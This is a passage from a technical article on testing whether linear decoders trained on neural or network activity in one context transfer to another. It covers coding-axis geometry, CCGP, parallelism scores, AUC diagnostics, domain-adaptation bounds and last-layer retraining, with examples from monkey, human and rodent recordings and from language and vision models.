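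Good transfer requires only that q be short compared with s and that d have little component along w, whereas invariance would require both d and q to be zero. The surround can therefore have a large effect on the layer in other directions. For example, suppose σ is 1 and s, d and q are at right angles, with lengths 2, 3 and 1. Then same-context accuracy is 98.7% and transfer accuracy is 91.0%, even though the coding axes are 53 degrees apart. A decoder for the surround's direction would score 99.9%, and making d a hundred times longer would not change the transfer accuracy.

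When q is zero, the four means are the corners of a parallelogram:

```
            −s+d ●───────────● s+d      surround right
                ╱           ╱
               ╱           ╱
         −s−d ●───────────● s−d         surround left
```

The horizontal sides are the coding axes, which are parallel and equally long. The slope of the other two sides is the threshold shift. If those two sides were vertical, the figure would be a rectangle, D would be zero, and the decoder would transfer without loss. An interaction moves the two corners where the arrows agree by q and the other two by −q. If q points out of the page, the figure twists and the coding axes are no longer parallel.

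The formula gives a sufficient condition for one decoder to transfer. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what a model's representations must look like for it to recognise familiar properties in combinations it has never seen. They proved that, under standard training and three formal requirements, each property must contribute its own component to a sum, and the components of different properties must be at right angles. In the notation above, q and s · d must both be zero, which gives the rectangle. The image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO had this structure only partly, and how closely they matched it correlated with their success on unseen combinations. This is consistent with the formula, in which a moderate interaction reduces transfer without eliminating it.

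### A check on real neurons, and a use for the interaction

Real activity may scatter more in some directions than others, and experimenters usually train a support vector machine, whose boundary need not be perpendicular to the line between the means. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* helps check how much these simplifications matter. Its value decoders used the activity of 929 neurons from five reward-related brain regions in monkeys that saw two gambles, one on each side of a screen. The paper derives a formula for transfer error equivalent to the one above with D = 0. The experimenters used the distances between the four means and the scatter along the decoder's axis to predict how well a decoder trained on one side would do on the other. The predictions were nearly identical to the measured scores of support vector machines. Assuming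 equal scatter in all directions therefore did little harm in these data, although the result doesn't show that the scatter was in fact equal.

The same derivation shows why a small training set lowers transfer accuracy. Errors in the estimated means tilt the decoder's weights in a random direction, which has the same effect as a real interaction.

An interaction can also be useful. Suppose a population's response to two gambles shown together is the sum of its responses to each. With y for value and c for side, a high-value gamble on the right and a low-value one on the left give

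(s + d + q) + (−s − d + q) = 2q

Exchanging the two values gives −2q. If q is zero, the two sums are identical, and no decoder can tell which value belongs to which side. The paper calls mixing up the sides a misbinding error and shows that the error rate depends on the interaction and the noise, but not on s or d. Perfect transfer is therefore a disadvantage for a system that must keep track of several objects at once.

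In the recordings, the posterior cingulate cortex had a strong interaction and the ventral striatum had no significant one. The other three regions were in between. They had enough interaction to predict fewer misbinding errors than chance, and enough shared code for a decoder to transfer.

### CCGP and the parallelism score

With more than one distractor, there are many ways to choose the training conditions. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, divide all the conditions of an experiment into two equal groups, a division they call a dichotomy. They train a decoder to separate the groups using some of the conditions in each, and test it on the rest. The CCGP is the average test performance over all choices of training conditions. They call a variable *abstract* if its CCGP is significantly higher than it would be if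 the condition means were at random positions.

This average can differ from transfer accuracy. If the four arrow means form a square with little noise, a decoder trained in either context transfers perfectly, yet Bernardi and colleagues calculate a CCGP of 75%. The average includes decoders trained on a diagonal pair, for example all arrows right against all arrows left. That decoder's boundary passes through both of the remaining means, so it scores 50%. Two of the four training pairs are diagonals, which brings the average down to 75%. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube and three training conditions from each side, CCGP is 100%.

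Their *parallelism score* (PS) measures the alignment of the coding axes directly, without training a decoder. For two contexts and the natural pairing of conditions, it is the cosine from the transfer formula:

cos θ = (|s|² − |q|²) / (|s + q||s − q|)

With eight conditions in two groups of four, the experimenter pairs each condition in one group with a condition in the other. Each pair defines a direction, so there are four directions and six angles between them. The score is the largest average cosine of these angles across the 24 possible pairings.

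A high PS usually goes with a high CCGP but doesn't guarantee it, because the cosine leaves out the lengths of the axes, the scatter and the threshold shift. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a decoder can fail despite parallel axes if the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions. It can also fail if the means form a slanted parallelogram instead of a rectangle, or if noise with an uneven shape pulls the decoder's weights away from the line between the means.

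### Shared directions or separate points

Suppose the four arrow means lie at random positions in a layer with many units. The vectors s, d and q then have about the same length and are nearly at right angles, so A and D are both close to zero and transfer accuracy is close to 50%. A flat boundary can still separate any two of the four means from the other two, so with low enough noise, linear decoders trained on all four kinds of display could recover the central direction, the surrounding direction, or whether the two agree. If the means instead form a rectangle, decoders transfer perfectly, but no linear decoder can distinguish agreeing from disagreeing arrows, because the midpoint of the two agreeing means is also the midpoint of the two disagreeing ones.

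There is a lot of room between these extremes. If q is at right angles to s and d, a linear decoder can detect agreement with accuracy Φ(|q|/σ). With |s| = 10σ and |q| = 3σ, this accuracy is 99.9%, and transfer accuracy for the central arrow is still almost 100%. Bernardi and colleagues found the same in simulations that displaced the corners of a cube in random directions. The means could support both high CCGP and nearly every dichotomy when noise was low, but increasing one reduced the other when noise was high.

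They looked for this compromise in two monkeys that learned to respond to four images by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. The correct responses followed one of two rule sets, which switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After a mistake revealed the switch, the monkeys did better than chance even on images they had not yet seen under the new rules. The hidden rule set, which the paper calls context, is the target variable. Context, reward and action together define eight conditions, which allow 35 dichotomies. The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

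In the period just before each image, a decoder could read most of the 35 dichotomies in all three areas, so ordinary decoding barely distinguished the variables that mattered from arbitrary groupings. Only a few dichotomies had high CCGP. The rule set and the previous reward were abstract in all three areas. The previous action was abstract in both prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, even though a decoder could read it there.

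The contrast is sharpest for the rule set. A decoder trained on all conditions identified the rule set with about 90% accuracy both in the anterior cingulate before the image and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after it. But at those times, CCGP for the rule set was about 80% in the anterior cingulate and at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

To measure how many groupings an area supports, Bernardi and colleagues averaged decoding accuracy over all 35 dichotomies. They call this average *shattering dimensionality*. It was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the image and about 0.88 after it. They compared these values with those of simulated populations whose means formed exact boxes, with side lengths chosen to reproduce the measured CCGP of the three variables. The brain areas scored higher than every simulated population, so their geometry was closer to a distorted box than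 to an exact one.

An artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units developed a similar geometry after the team trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Linear decoders trained on the second hidden layer could report nearly all 35 groupings of the digits, with an average accuracy of 96%. Only the two groupings the network had learned to report had CCGP significantly above that of randomly placed means.

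### Does the geometry affect behaviour?

Bernardi and colleagues also found that CCGP for the rule set was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. The drop in ordinary decoding was not significant, and they concluded that the geometry is related to performance in a way that decodability is not. The evidence that geometry is related to performance is stronger than the evidence that decodability isn't. Ordinary decoding fell by 5 to 7 points, nearly as much as CCGP in the prefrontal areas, but the estimates were about three times as uncertain.

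Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied the same measures to Llama and Qwen language models doing a similar task in text, with four nonsense words in place of the images. They compared sessions in which a model inferred the new rules after one mistake with sessions in which it did not. CCGP for the hidden rule was 0.850 with inference and 0.754 without it, and the PS was 0.495 with inference and 0.407 without it. A cosine of 0.495 corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees, so the axes were far from parallel even in the successful sessions. CCGP can still be high at that angle if the means are far apart relative to the scatter. In another analysis, which grouped the conditions differently, the PS was almost the same, at 0.481, but CCGP was only 0.591, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

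They then trained the models to make the coding directions for the rule, the response and the outcome more parallel across conditions, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Constraining the middle or higher layers helped much more than constraining the lower ones. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a correlation, but the constraint uses labels for the hidden rule. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from teaching the models which trials belong together rather than from making the directions parallel.

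### A theory for many tasks at once

A property that is irrelevant in one task may be the target in the next, so a layer that serves many tasks needs a geometry that suits all of them. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) derives a formula for how well linear readouts perform across such tasks. Each stimulus has *latent variables*, the underlying properties that generated it, such as an object's size, angle and position. Each task divides the space of these variables in two with a randomly oriented flat boundary. A readout learns the task from n labelled examples, and its weights are the average of the activations multiplied by their labels, 1 or −1. With equal numbers of each label, these weights point along the difference between the two class means, as in the derivation above.

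Averaged over tasks, the error rate on new stimuli is

E = (1/π) arctan √(π/(2nr²P) + 1/F + 1/N − 1)

Four properties of the activity determine it:

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| r, neural–latent correlation | how strongly single units vary with the latent variables |
| P, neural dimension | how many directions the activity spreads over |
| F, signal–signal factorization | how far the latent variables have separate and equally strong directions |
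| N, signal–noise factorization | how far the remaining variability stays out of those directions |

The error falls when any one of them rises and the others stay the same. Let X be the covariance matrix of the activations, Z that of the latent variables, and K the matrix of covariances between activations and latent variables. Writing Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the definitions are

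r = Tr(KKᵀ) / (Tr(X) Tr(Z))

P = Tr(X)² / Tr(X²)

F = Tr(KKᵀ)² / (Tr(Z) Tr(KᵀKZ⁻¹KᵀK))

N = Tr(KKᵀ)² / (Tr(Z) Tr(Kᵀ(X − KZ⁻¹Kᵀ)K))

P equals k when the activity varies equally in k directions and not at all in any other. r and P appear only in the term divided by n, the number of training examples, so they matter less as n grows. F and N limit accuracy however large n is.

The derivation assumes Gaussian activations and latent variables, so Wakhloo and colleagues tested the formula on data that break this assumption. They passed 40 latent variables through a random network to scramble them, then trained a second network on 500 tasks based on the original variables. The formula closely predicted readout errors on 300 new tasks in the layers of both networks. In the trained network, F and N rose steadily up to the layer before the output. Its nonlinear steps increased P and reduced r, while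 its linear steps did the reverse. The error changed little from one step to the next, so two layers with nearly the same error could have quite different geometries.

A harder case was a vision network trained to locate 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs. The formula's predictions were slightly biased, but they accounted for 98.8% of the variance in measured error across the network's layers.

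The formula also predicted readout errors accurately in recordings from monkeys that viewed objects of varying size, position and angle. Errors were lower in V4 than in the raw pixels, and lower still in IT. The clearest change in IT was a rise in N, meaning that variability unrelated to the object's properties overlapped less with the directions that coded those properties. The paper advises caution about comparing areas in this way because the electrodes often picked up several neurons at once.

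The theory also predicts that the best code gives little space to less informative variables when examples are scarce, and expands them as examples accumulate. Eight rats learning to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze provided a partial test. Over the first four of eight sessions, errors in decoding the rats' position and velocity from activity in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex fell quickly, as did the rats' own mistakes. After that, P rose and r fell, as the theory predicts for a code close to the optimum. The earlier sessions did not follow this pattern, which Wakhloo and colleagues attribute to codes that were still far from optimal.

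*How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026), published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes the formula as showing how well knowledge transfers to new situations. The theory covers a narrower case, in which each readout learns from labelled examples of its own task and the test stimuli have the same statistics as the training stimuli. Wakhloo and colleagues leave test sets with different statistics to future work. In terms of the arrow displays, their readout is a pooled decoder.

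The difference matters most for the interaction. If y and c are the latent variables, F falls when s and d overlap, which also causes threshold shifts. But an interaction q at right angles to both s and d has no effect on F or N. With unlimited training data, the predicted error would not depend on q's length, but the accuracy of a decoder trained in only one context would fall towards chance as q approached the length of s.

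## What a near-chance result means

Suppose a decoder for the central arrow's direction, trained with the surround pointing right, scores 50% when the surround points left. A score near chance has at least five possible explanations. The most obvious is that the layer has a separate code for each context. The layer may instead have no readable code in either context, a single code whose threshold is in the wrong place, or a code that reverses in some contexts. The decoder may also have learned something other than the arrow's direction.

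Experimenters can't distinguish these explanations by accuracy alone, so they also use the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). This is the probability that the decoder's output is higher for a randomly chosen picture whose central arrow points right than for a randomly chosen one whose central arrow points left. It depends only on how the decoder ranks the pictures, so moving the threshold doesn't change it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

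The two-context formula gives the scores to expect from each arrangement. In the table below, σ is 1, and d is zero except in the threshold-shift row.

| Cause | Set-up | Same-context accuracy | Transfer accuracy | AUC after transfer | Pooled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No linear information | s and q both zero | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Perpendicular coding axes | s + q and s − q at right angles, each of length 3 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.50 | 98% |
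| Threshold shift | q zero, s of length 3, d = s | 99.9% | 50% | 1.00 | 75% |
| Reversed code | s zero, q of length 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 50% |
| Local cue | target's effect of length 3, cue's effect of length 6 | 100% | 50% | 0.74 | 99.9% |

### No linear information

If s and q are both zero, the central arrow has no effect on the layer's average activations in either context. Same-context accuracy is at chance, so there is nothing to transfer and the test can't measure tolerance. The first layer of the networks in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* is an example. Chance was 25%, and a pooled decoder for the target's direction scored only 27%, so transfer accuracy had to be about 25%.

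Same-context accuracy has to be high in the test context too. Karapanagiotidis, Morland and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals*, recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 11 people. In one condition, squares moved horizontally or vertically. In the other, squares flashed in diagonal pairs, which people saw as moving sometimes horizontally and sometimes vertically. Decoders identified the direction of real motion almost perfectly, but the direction of illusory motion only 56% of the time. Decoders did not transfer between the two conditions.

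Even if the code were fully shared, a decoder trained on real motion could hardly have scored much above 56% on the illusion. In the two-context model, 56% corresponds to a margin of 0.15 standard deviations. Coding axes 60 degrees apart would halve that margin and lower accuracy to 53%, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 11 people. The transfer from illusory to real motion is slightly more informative, because a decoder trained on noisy data can do well on clean data. But it can do so only if the noisy data determined its weights reasonably well, which may not be true of a decoder that scores 56% in its own condition.

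If a linear decoder scores at chance in both contexts, the layer may still carry information about the target, but in a form too tangled for the decoder to read, like information about faces on the retina. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* that reading an image's category from the retina would take something as complicated as the ventral stream. Such tangling often explains a near-chance score in an early layer of a deep network.

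### Perpendicular coding axes

When the two coding axes each have length 3, a decoder trained in either context scores Φ(3), or 99.9%, in that context. If the axes are at right angles, cos θ is zero and the same decoder scores Φ(0), or 50%, in the other context. The code is then fully context-specific, which is how most people interpret a failed transfer.

A pooled decoder still does well. Its best weights point along s, halfway between the two axes. The length of s is 3/√2, or 2.12, so the decoder scores Φ(2.12), or 98%, in both contexts. Using one set of weights for two perpendicular codes therefore lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points.

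The pooled decoder's accuracy falls as the number of contexts grows. If K contexts have mutually perpendicular axes of length 3, its margin is 3/√K, which gives an accuracy of 93% with four contexts and 84% with nine. The decoder trained on nine would score 50% in a tenth context whose axis is perpendicular to all the others. A high pooled score therefore shows that one readout can work in all the contexts it was trained on, but it is not evidence of a shared code.

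*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern for linear decoders (probes) that use a language model's activations to predict whether its long answers are correct. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separable when the training and test data came from the same distribution. The separation weakened when the experimenters left the test dataset out of training, and largely disappeared when they trained on different tasks. Probes trained and tested within each distribution still performed well, so the information was present in each one. These results rule out a lack of linear information, but they are also consistent with decoders having learned cues specific to each dataset.

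### Threshold shift

Suppose the surrounding arrows affect the layer in exactly the same way as the central one, so that q is zero and d equals s. With s of length 3, the four means lie on a line:

| Central arrow | Surrounding arrows | Position along the coding axis |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 6 |
| left | right | 0 |
| right | left | 0 |
| left | left | −6 |

A decoder trained with the surround pointing right puts its threshold at 3. When the surround points left, both means are well below 3, so the decoder almost always answers "left" and scores 50%. Its ranking of the pictures is nearly perfect, however. For two Gaussian groups of outputs, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the formula

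AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where d′ is the distance between the groups' means divided by the standard deviation of each group. Here d′ is 6 and the AUC is above 0.9999. Moving the threshold from 3 to −3 raises accuracy from 50% to 99.9%.

An experimenter has to calculate the AUC separately in each test context. Merging the pictures from both contexts of this example before ranking them would make the two mixed displays overlap, and the AUC would fall to about 0.87.

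A pooled decoder scores only 75%, because the two mixed displays have the same distribution of activations. It gets half of the mixed displays right by chance, and nearly all of the others. No nonlinear decoder could do better on the mixed displays, so neither could a later layer that receives its input only from this one. In this case the failed transfer reflects a real loss of information, even though the coding axes are perfectly aligned.

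The loss disappears if the surround also affects the layer in another direction. Let d be s plus a vector of length 3 at right angles to s. A pooled decoder can then use the new direction to tell which way the surround points, subtract the surround's contribution, and reach 98% accuracy. The original decoder's transfer accuracy is still 50%, because that decoder gives the new direction no weight.

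Real shifts are usually smaller. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that distinguish correct from incorrect medical answers. With the language model Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained on text in textbook style had an AUC of 0.73 on that style, 0.75 on text in a patient's style and 0.72 on colloquial text. But a threshold tuned on one style did not transfer to the others. Across the models tested, accuracy with a fixed threshold was 64–74% on textbook style and 54–68% on the other styles. An experimenter who saw only the lowest accuracies could mistake a poorly placed threshold for a loss of the code.

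### Reversed code

If s is zero and q has length 3, the coding axis in one context points in exactly the opposite direction to the axis in the other. A decoder trained in one context gets nearly every answer wrong in the other. Transfer accuracy is Φ(−3), or 0.1%, which nobody would mistake for chance. The trouble starts with averaging. Suppose the surrounding arrows can appear in four layouts, A to D, and the code for the central arrow is the same in the first three but reversed in D:

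| Trained in | Tested in A | Tested in B | Tested in C | Tested in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| C | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Six of the twelve transfers have accuracy near 100% and the other six have accuracy near 0%, so the average is 50%. The full matrix shows this split.

In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder trained on a person's own position scored 73% for the chased prey and 32% for the unchased prey. The average, 52.5%, is near chance only because it combines a score above chance with one below it. A decoder trained on the chased prey scored 26% for the unchased prey, so the reversal was not specific to one training set. A decoder trained on where the person was looking scored 44% for the unchased prey,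 which was not significantly different from chance. The angles between the decoders' weights were consistent with this difference, as gaze and the unchased prey were the only pair whose coding axes were close to perpendicular.

The same recordings show that a decoder can fail to transfer between two closely related codes. A linear transformation of the activity for one prey predicted 92% of the variance in the activity for the other. But a decoder's fixed weights don't adjust for that transformation, so it can fail or give reversed predictions even when the transformation is simple.

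Decoders often score reliably below chance on brain recordings. *Shared neural codes of recognition memory* found such scores for decoders trained on faces and objects that people had learned in the laboratory, but not for decoders trained on famous faces or familiar music. The paper suggests that the below-chance scores may be related to control processes, but says that researchers do not yet understand such reversals in general. A score below chance is good evidence that the contexts share a coding direction, but it does not explain why the sign changes.

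### Local cue

The decoder may rely on something that predicts the target only in the training context. Suppose a bug in the drawing program places right-pointing central arrows slightly higher than left-pointing ones when the surround points right. When the surround points left, the height is random. The central arrow's direction shifts the layer's activations by a length of 3 in both contexts, and its height shifts them by a length of 6 in a perpendicular direction.

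The best linear decoder for the first context gives the two effects weights of 3 and 6. For a right-pointing arrow, its average output is 3 × 3 + 6 × 6 = 45. In the other context, half of the right-pointing arrows are low, and for these the average output is 9 − 36 = −27. The decoder's output therefore depends mainly on height, and its accuracy is 50%. Its AUC is 0.74 because the arrow's direction still affects the ranking among pictures with the same height. The best new threshold raises accuracy to only about 70%, whereas changing the threshold would fully correct a pure threshold shift.

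By contrast, a decoder trained in the other context, where height is useless, gives it no weight and scores 99.9% in both contexts. A large asymmetry in the matrix is therefore a reason to look for a local cue, though differences in noise can also cause an asymmetry.

A decoder can pick up such a cue even if the cue doesn't improve its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses a case where the features that carry a concept are enough to classify every example correctly. A classifier that maximises the margin, such as a support vector machine, still gives some weight to unrelated features that correlate with the concept, because doing so widens the margin. For example, if one unit is 1 or −1 according to the target and a second unit always has the same value as the first, a boundary that uses only the first unit is at a distance of 1 from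 the examples. A boundary that uses both is at a distance of √2, which is the larger margin.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) provides a possible example from robotics. It describes probes that warn of failures in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot using camera images and instructions. A logistic probe fitted on episodes where something blocked part of the view had an AUC of 0.972 on those episodes and 0.689 on episodes where the camera shook instead. A simpler probe that used a single direction had AUCs of 0.654 and 0.635. Much of the logistic probe's advantage was thus specific to the blocked views. But the 0.972 comes from the same data used to fit the probe, so some of the drop may be ordinary overfitting to those episodes.

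Some local cues come from the design of the test. Within a single context, agreement between the centre and the surround perfectly predicts the central arrow's direction, and balancing the pictures cannot remove this cue. A decoder that relies on this cue scores below chance in the other context.

### Working out the cause

An experimenter with a near-chance average can narrow down the explanation in this order:

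1. Check the accuracy of each context's own decoder. If it is near chance in either context, transfer between them is uninformative.
2. Look at the full matrix for values below chance, for groups of contexts that transfer to each other and for transfers that work in one direction only.
3. Calculate the AUC of the transferred decoder in each test context. If it is close to that of the context's own decoder, refit the threshold on some pictures from the test context and score the decoder on the rest.
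4. Train a pooled decoder. If it does well, one set of weights can serve all of these contexts.
5. Measure the angle between the decoders trained in different contexts.
6. With more than two possible answers, look at which wrong answers the decoder gives.

An experimenter can convert any AUC into a d′ using AUC = Φ(d′/√2). *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* divides the d′ of the transferred decoder by the d′ of a decoder trained in the new context, and calls the result the share kept. In the two-context model, this share equals cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two coding axes. If the transferred decoder has an AUC of 0.75 and the context's own decoder has 0.95, the share is 0.41 and the axes are about 66 degrees apart. A threshold shift doesn't affect this estimate.

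The angle between two lists of decoder weights is less reliable. If two units always have identical activations, and one decoder uses only the first unit while the other uses only the second, their weights are perpendicular even though they give the same answer to every picture. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) weights the cosine by the covariance of the activations, which turns it into a correlation between the two decoders' outputs. In its main experiment, a linear fit between this measure and AUC on new distributions had an R² of 0.98, but the R² fell to 0.79 for decoders that used the difference between the class means. The relationship also needs roughly balanced classes and well-separated activations, so the measure is least reliable for layers where the target is hard to decode.

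The best way to show the wrong answers from step 6 is a *confusion matrix*, which counts how often the decoder gives each answer for each true value. With four arrow directions, a decoder that always outputs "up" and one that picks directions at random both score 25%. Always outputting "up" fills a single column of the matrix, which suggests a threshold shift, while random answers fill the matrix evenly. If most wrong answers match the surrounding arrows, the layer probably codes direction without separating the centre from the surround.

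*Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex for generalizing the structure* used errors in this way. Mice solved a series of problems in which they started each trial at one port and then chose between two others, with the ports' positions changing between problems. When a decoder trained on prefrontal activity from one problem made mistakes on another, it mostly confused events from the same stage of a trial. A decoder trained on activity from CA1, part of the hippocampus, tended to choose the event that had happened at the same physical port during training. The errors showed what each region coded most strongly, which accuracy alone could not show.

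Another check is to try a different type of decoder, because the choice of decoder can change which network appears most tolerant. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared 15 pretrained networks for classifying images of blood cells. With linear decoders, average scores on the original laboratory's images were between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1. But the networks' ranking on those images correlated only weakly with their ranking on the most different set of images, and changing the regularisation a millionfold did not fix this. Rankings based on each image's nearest neighbours carried over more consistently.

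### A bound on the transfer error

Machine-learning theorists have studied the same problem under the name of domain adaptation, where the goal is to train a classifier on one kind of data and use it on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly this can go. For a linear decoder h and two contexts, it is

error in test context ≤ error in training context + ½ × divergence + λ

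The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates across the two contexts that any single linear decoder can achieve. The divergence depends on how often two linear decoders disagree with each other, which can differ between the contexts. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of linear decoders.

The proof is short. Let h* be the decoder with combined error λ.

1. In the test context, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
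2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree in the test context at most ½ × divergence more often than in the training context.
3. In the training context, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

These contributions add up to the error of h in the training context, plus half the divergence, plus λ, the sum of the errors of h* in both contexts.

The bound distinguishes a failure to find a decoder that works in both contexts from the absence of one. With perpendicular coding axes, the training error is 0.1%. The best shared decoder is wrong 1.7% of the time in each context, so λ is 3.4%. Since the test error is 50%, the divergence term must be at least 46%. It is this large because the decoder trained in one context and the pooled decoder agree on almost every picture there, but on only half of the pictures in the other context. Because they agree so closely in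 the training context, the training data could not be used to tell which of them would transfer.

When the code is reversed and d is zero, the unlabeled activations have the same distribution in both contexts, so the divergence is zero. But every decoder that is right in one context is wrong in the other, so λ is 100%. The bound is 100.1%, and the actual error is 99.9%. This is the only case in which training on both contexts would not help.

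In most applications nobody can measure λ, because the new data have no labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it as a term that cannot be estimated and that reflects how hard the problem was to begin with. In decoder experiments, however, the experimenter knows the right answer for every picture. The pooled decoder's error rates in the two contexts add up to at least λ, so a low pooled error proves that λ is small. A high pooled error does not prove that λ is large, because training a support vector machine does not directly minimise the number of errors. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that finding the exact optimum is usually intractable for linear classifiers, and that the bound is often very loose. The bound is also only an upper limit on error, so small terms guarantee good transfer but large ones do not guarantee bad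 transfer.

### What the rest of the network can do

A network may still do the task when a decoder fails to transfer at one layer, because later layers can combine activations in ways that a linear decoder can't. Suppose a layer has two units with activations u and v, where u is 1 when the centre and surround point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and v is 1 when the surround points right and −1 when it points left. A decoder trained with the surround pointing right relies on u, whose relation to the centre's direction reverses when the surround points left, so transfer accuracy is 0%. A later layer could still recover the centre's direction by multiplying u and v.

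Suppose the next layer has two units that compute u + v and −u − v, then apply rectification, the standard operation in deep networks, which replaces negative values with zero. When the central arrow points right, the first unit is 2 if the surround points right, and the second is 2 if the surround points left. When the central arrow points left, both are zero. A decoder trained in either context uses only the unit that is active there, so transfer accuracy is 50%. But a third layer that adds the two units gets 2 for every right-pointing arrow and 0 for every left-pointing one, so transfer accuracy is 100%. The network therefore solves the task perfectly using two layers in which the transfer test fails.

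A linear readout may also succeed if it learns from more varied examples. The last layer of an image classifier is a linear decoder of the layer before it, trained on whatever mixture of contexts the training data contain. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied classifiers trained on misleading mixtures. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A network trained on it does poorly with waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

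They kept the rest of the network fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of examples in which every combination of class and misleading property was equally common. The table gives accuracy for the combination with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading property | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
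| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences are related | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | identity groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The second-to-last layer had therefore carried much more usable information than the network's answers suggested. Another version of the Waterbirds experiment showed this without retraining. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds had an accuracy of 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test pictures' backgrounds with plain grey, its worst accuracy was 94%.

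In another set of experiments, each image had a simple digit in its top half and a harder picture, which defined the correct answer, in its bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, the network relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on mismatched images. A new linear decoder could still recover the answer well when the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing. It did less well when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, unless at least 1% of the training images were mismatched. If a feature is hard to learn and a perfect shortcut is available, the network may never learn the feature properly.

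Later work explains much of the improvement. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why retraining seemed to help even with unbalanced data. When they controlled the balance directly, retraining improved the worst group's accuracy only if the new data were better balanced than the original training data. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the new layer benefited from a wider margin on examples the network had not seen. In the transfer test, then, retraining a decoder on new pictures from the same context should not be expected to help. The decoder needs pictures in which the misleading relationship breaks down.

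It is too strong to say, as a general rule, that ordinary training already gives sufficient representations for rare groups, which is how *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) summarises the evidence. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training data had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%.

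Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of the image activated individual units. Some units responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and the new last layer mostly separated these correctly. It also kept units that responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. A linear readout can correct such a unit only if other units show how much of its activity comes from the patch. Le and colleagues caution that the activation maps used in this analysis may be inaccurate.

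Networks with almost identical accuracy on their original classes can also differ markedly in how much a new readout recovers. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, found this when they trained many image classifiers with different settings, then fitted new linear readouts to classes that the networks had never seen. The networks that did worse on the new classes tended to have represented each original class in fewer dimensions.

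## What a high score does not show

A transfer score above chance counts against a fully context-specific code, in which the coding axes are perpendicular, but it leaves open everything between that extreme and complete invariance. Suppose the coding axes have length 3, σ is 1 and there is no threshold shift. A transfer accuracy of 55% on 5,000 pictures is seven standard errors above chance, but according to the two-context formula the axes are 88 degrees apart. A score near 100% is also possible when the axis changes direction considerably. If the axes instead have length 6, a decoder scores 99.9% in a context whose axis is 60 degrees from the one in its training context.

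Brain scans raise a further problem. A decoder can transfer between two contexts there even if no neuron carries the target in both.

### Position and orientation in the primary visual cortex

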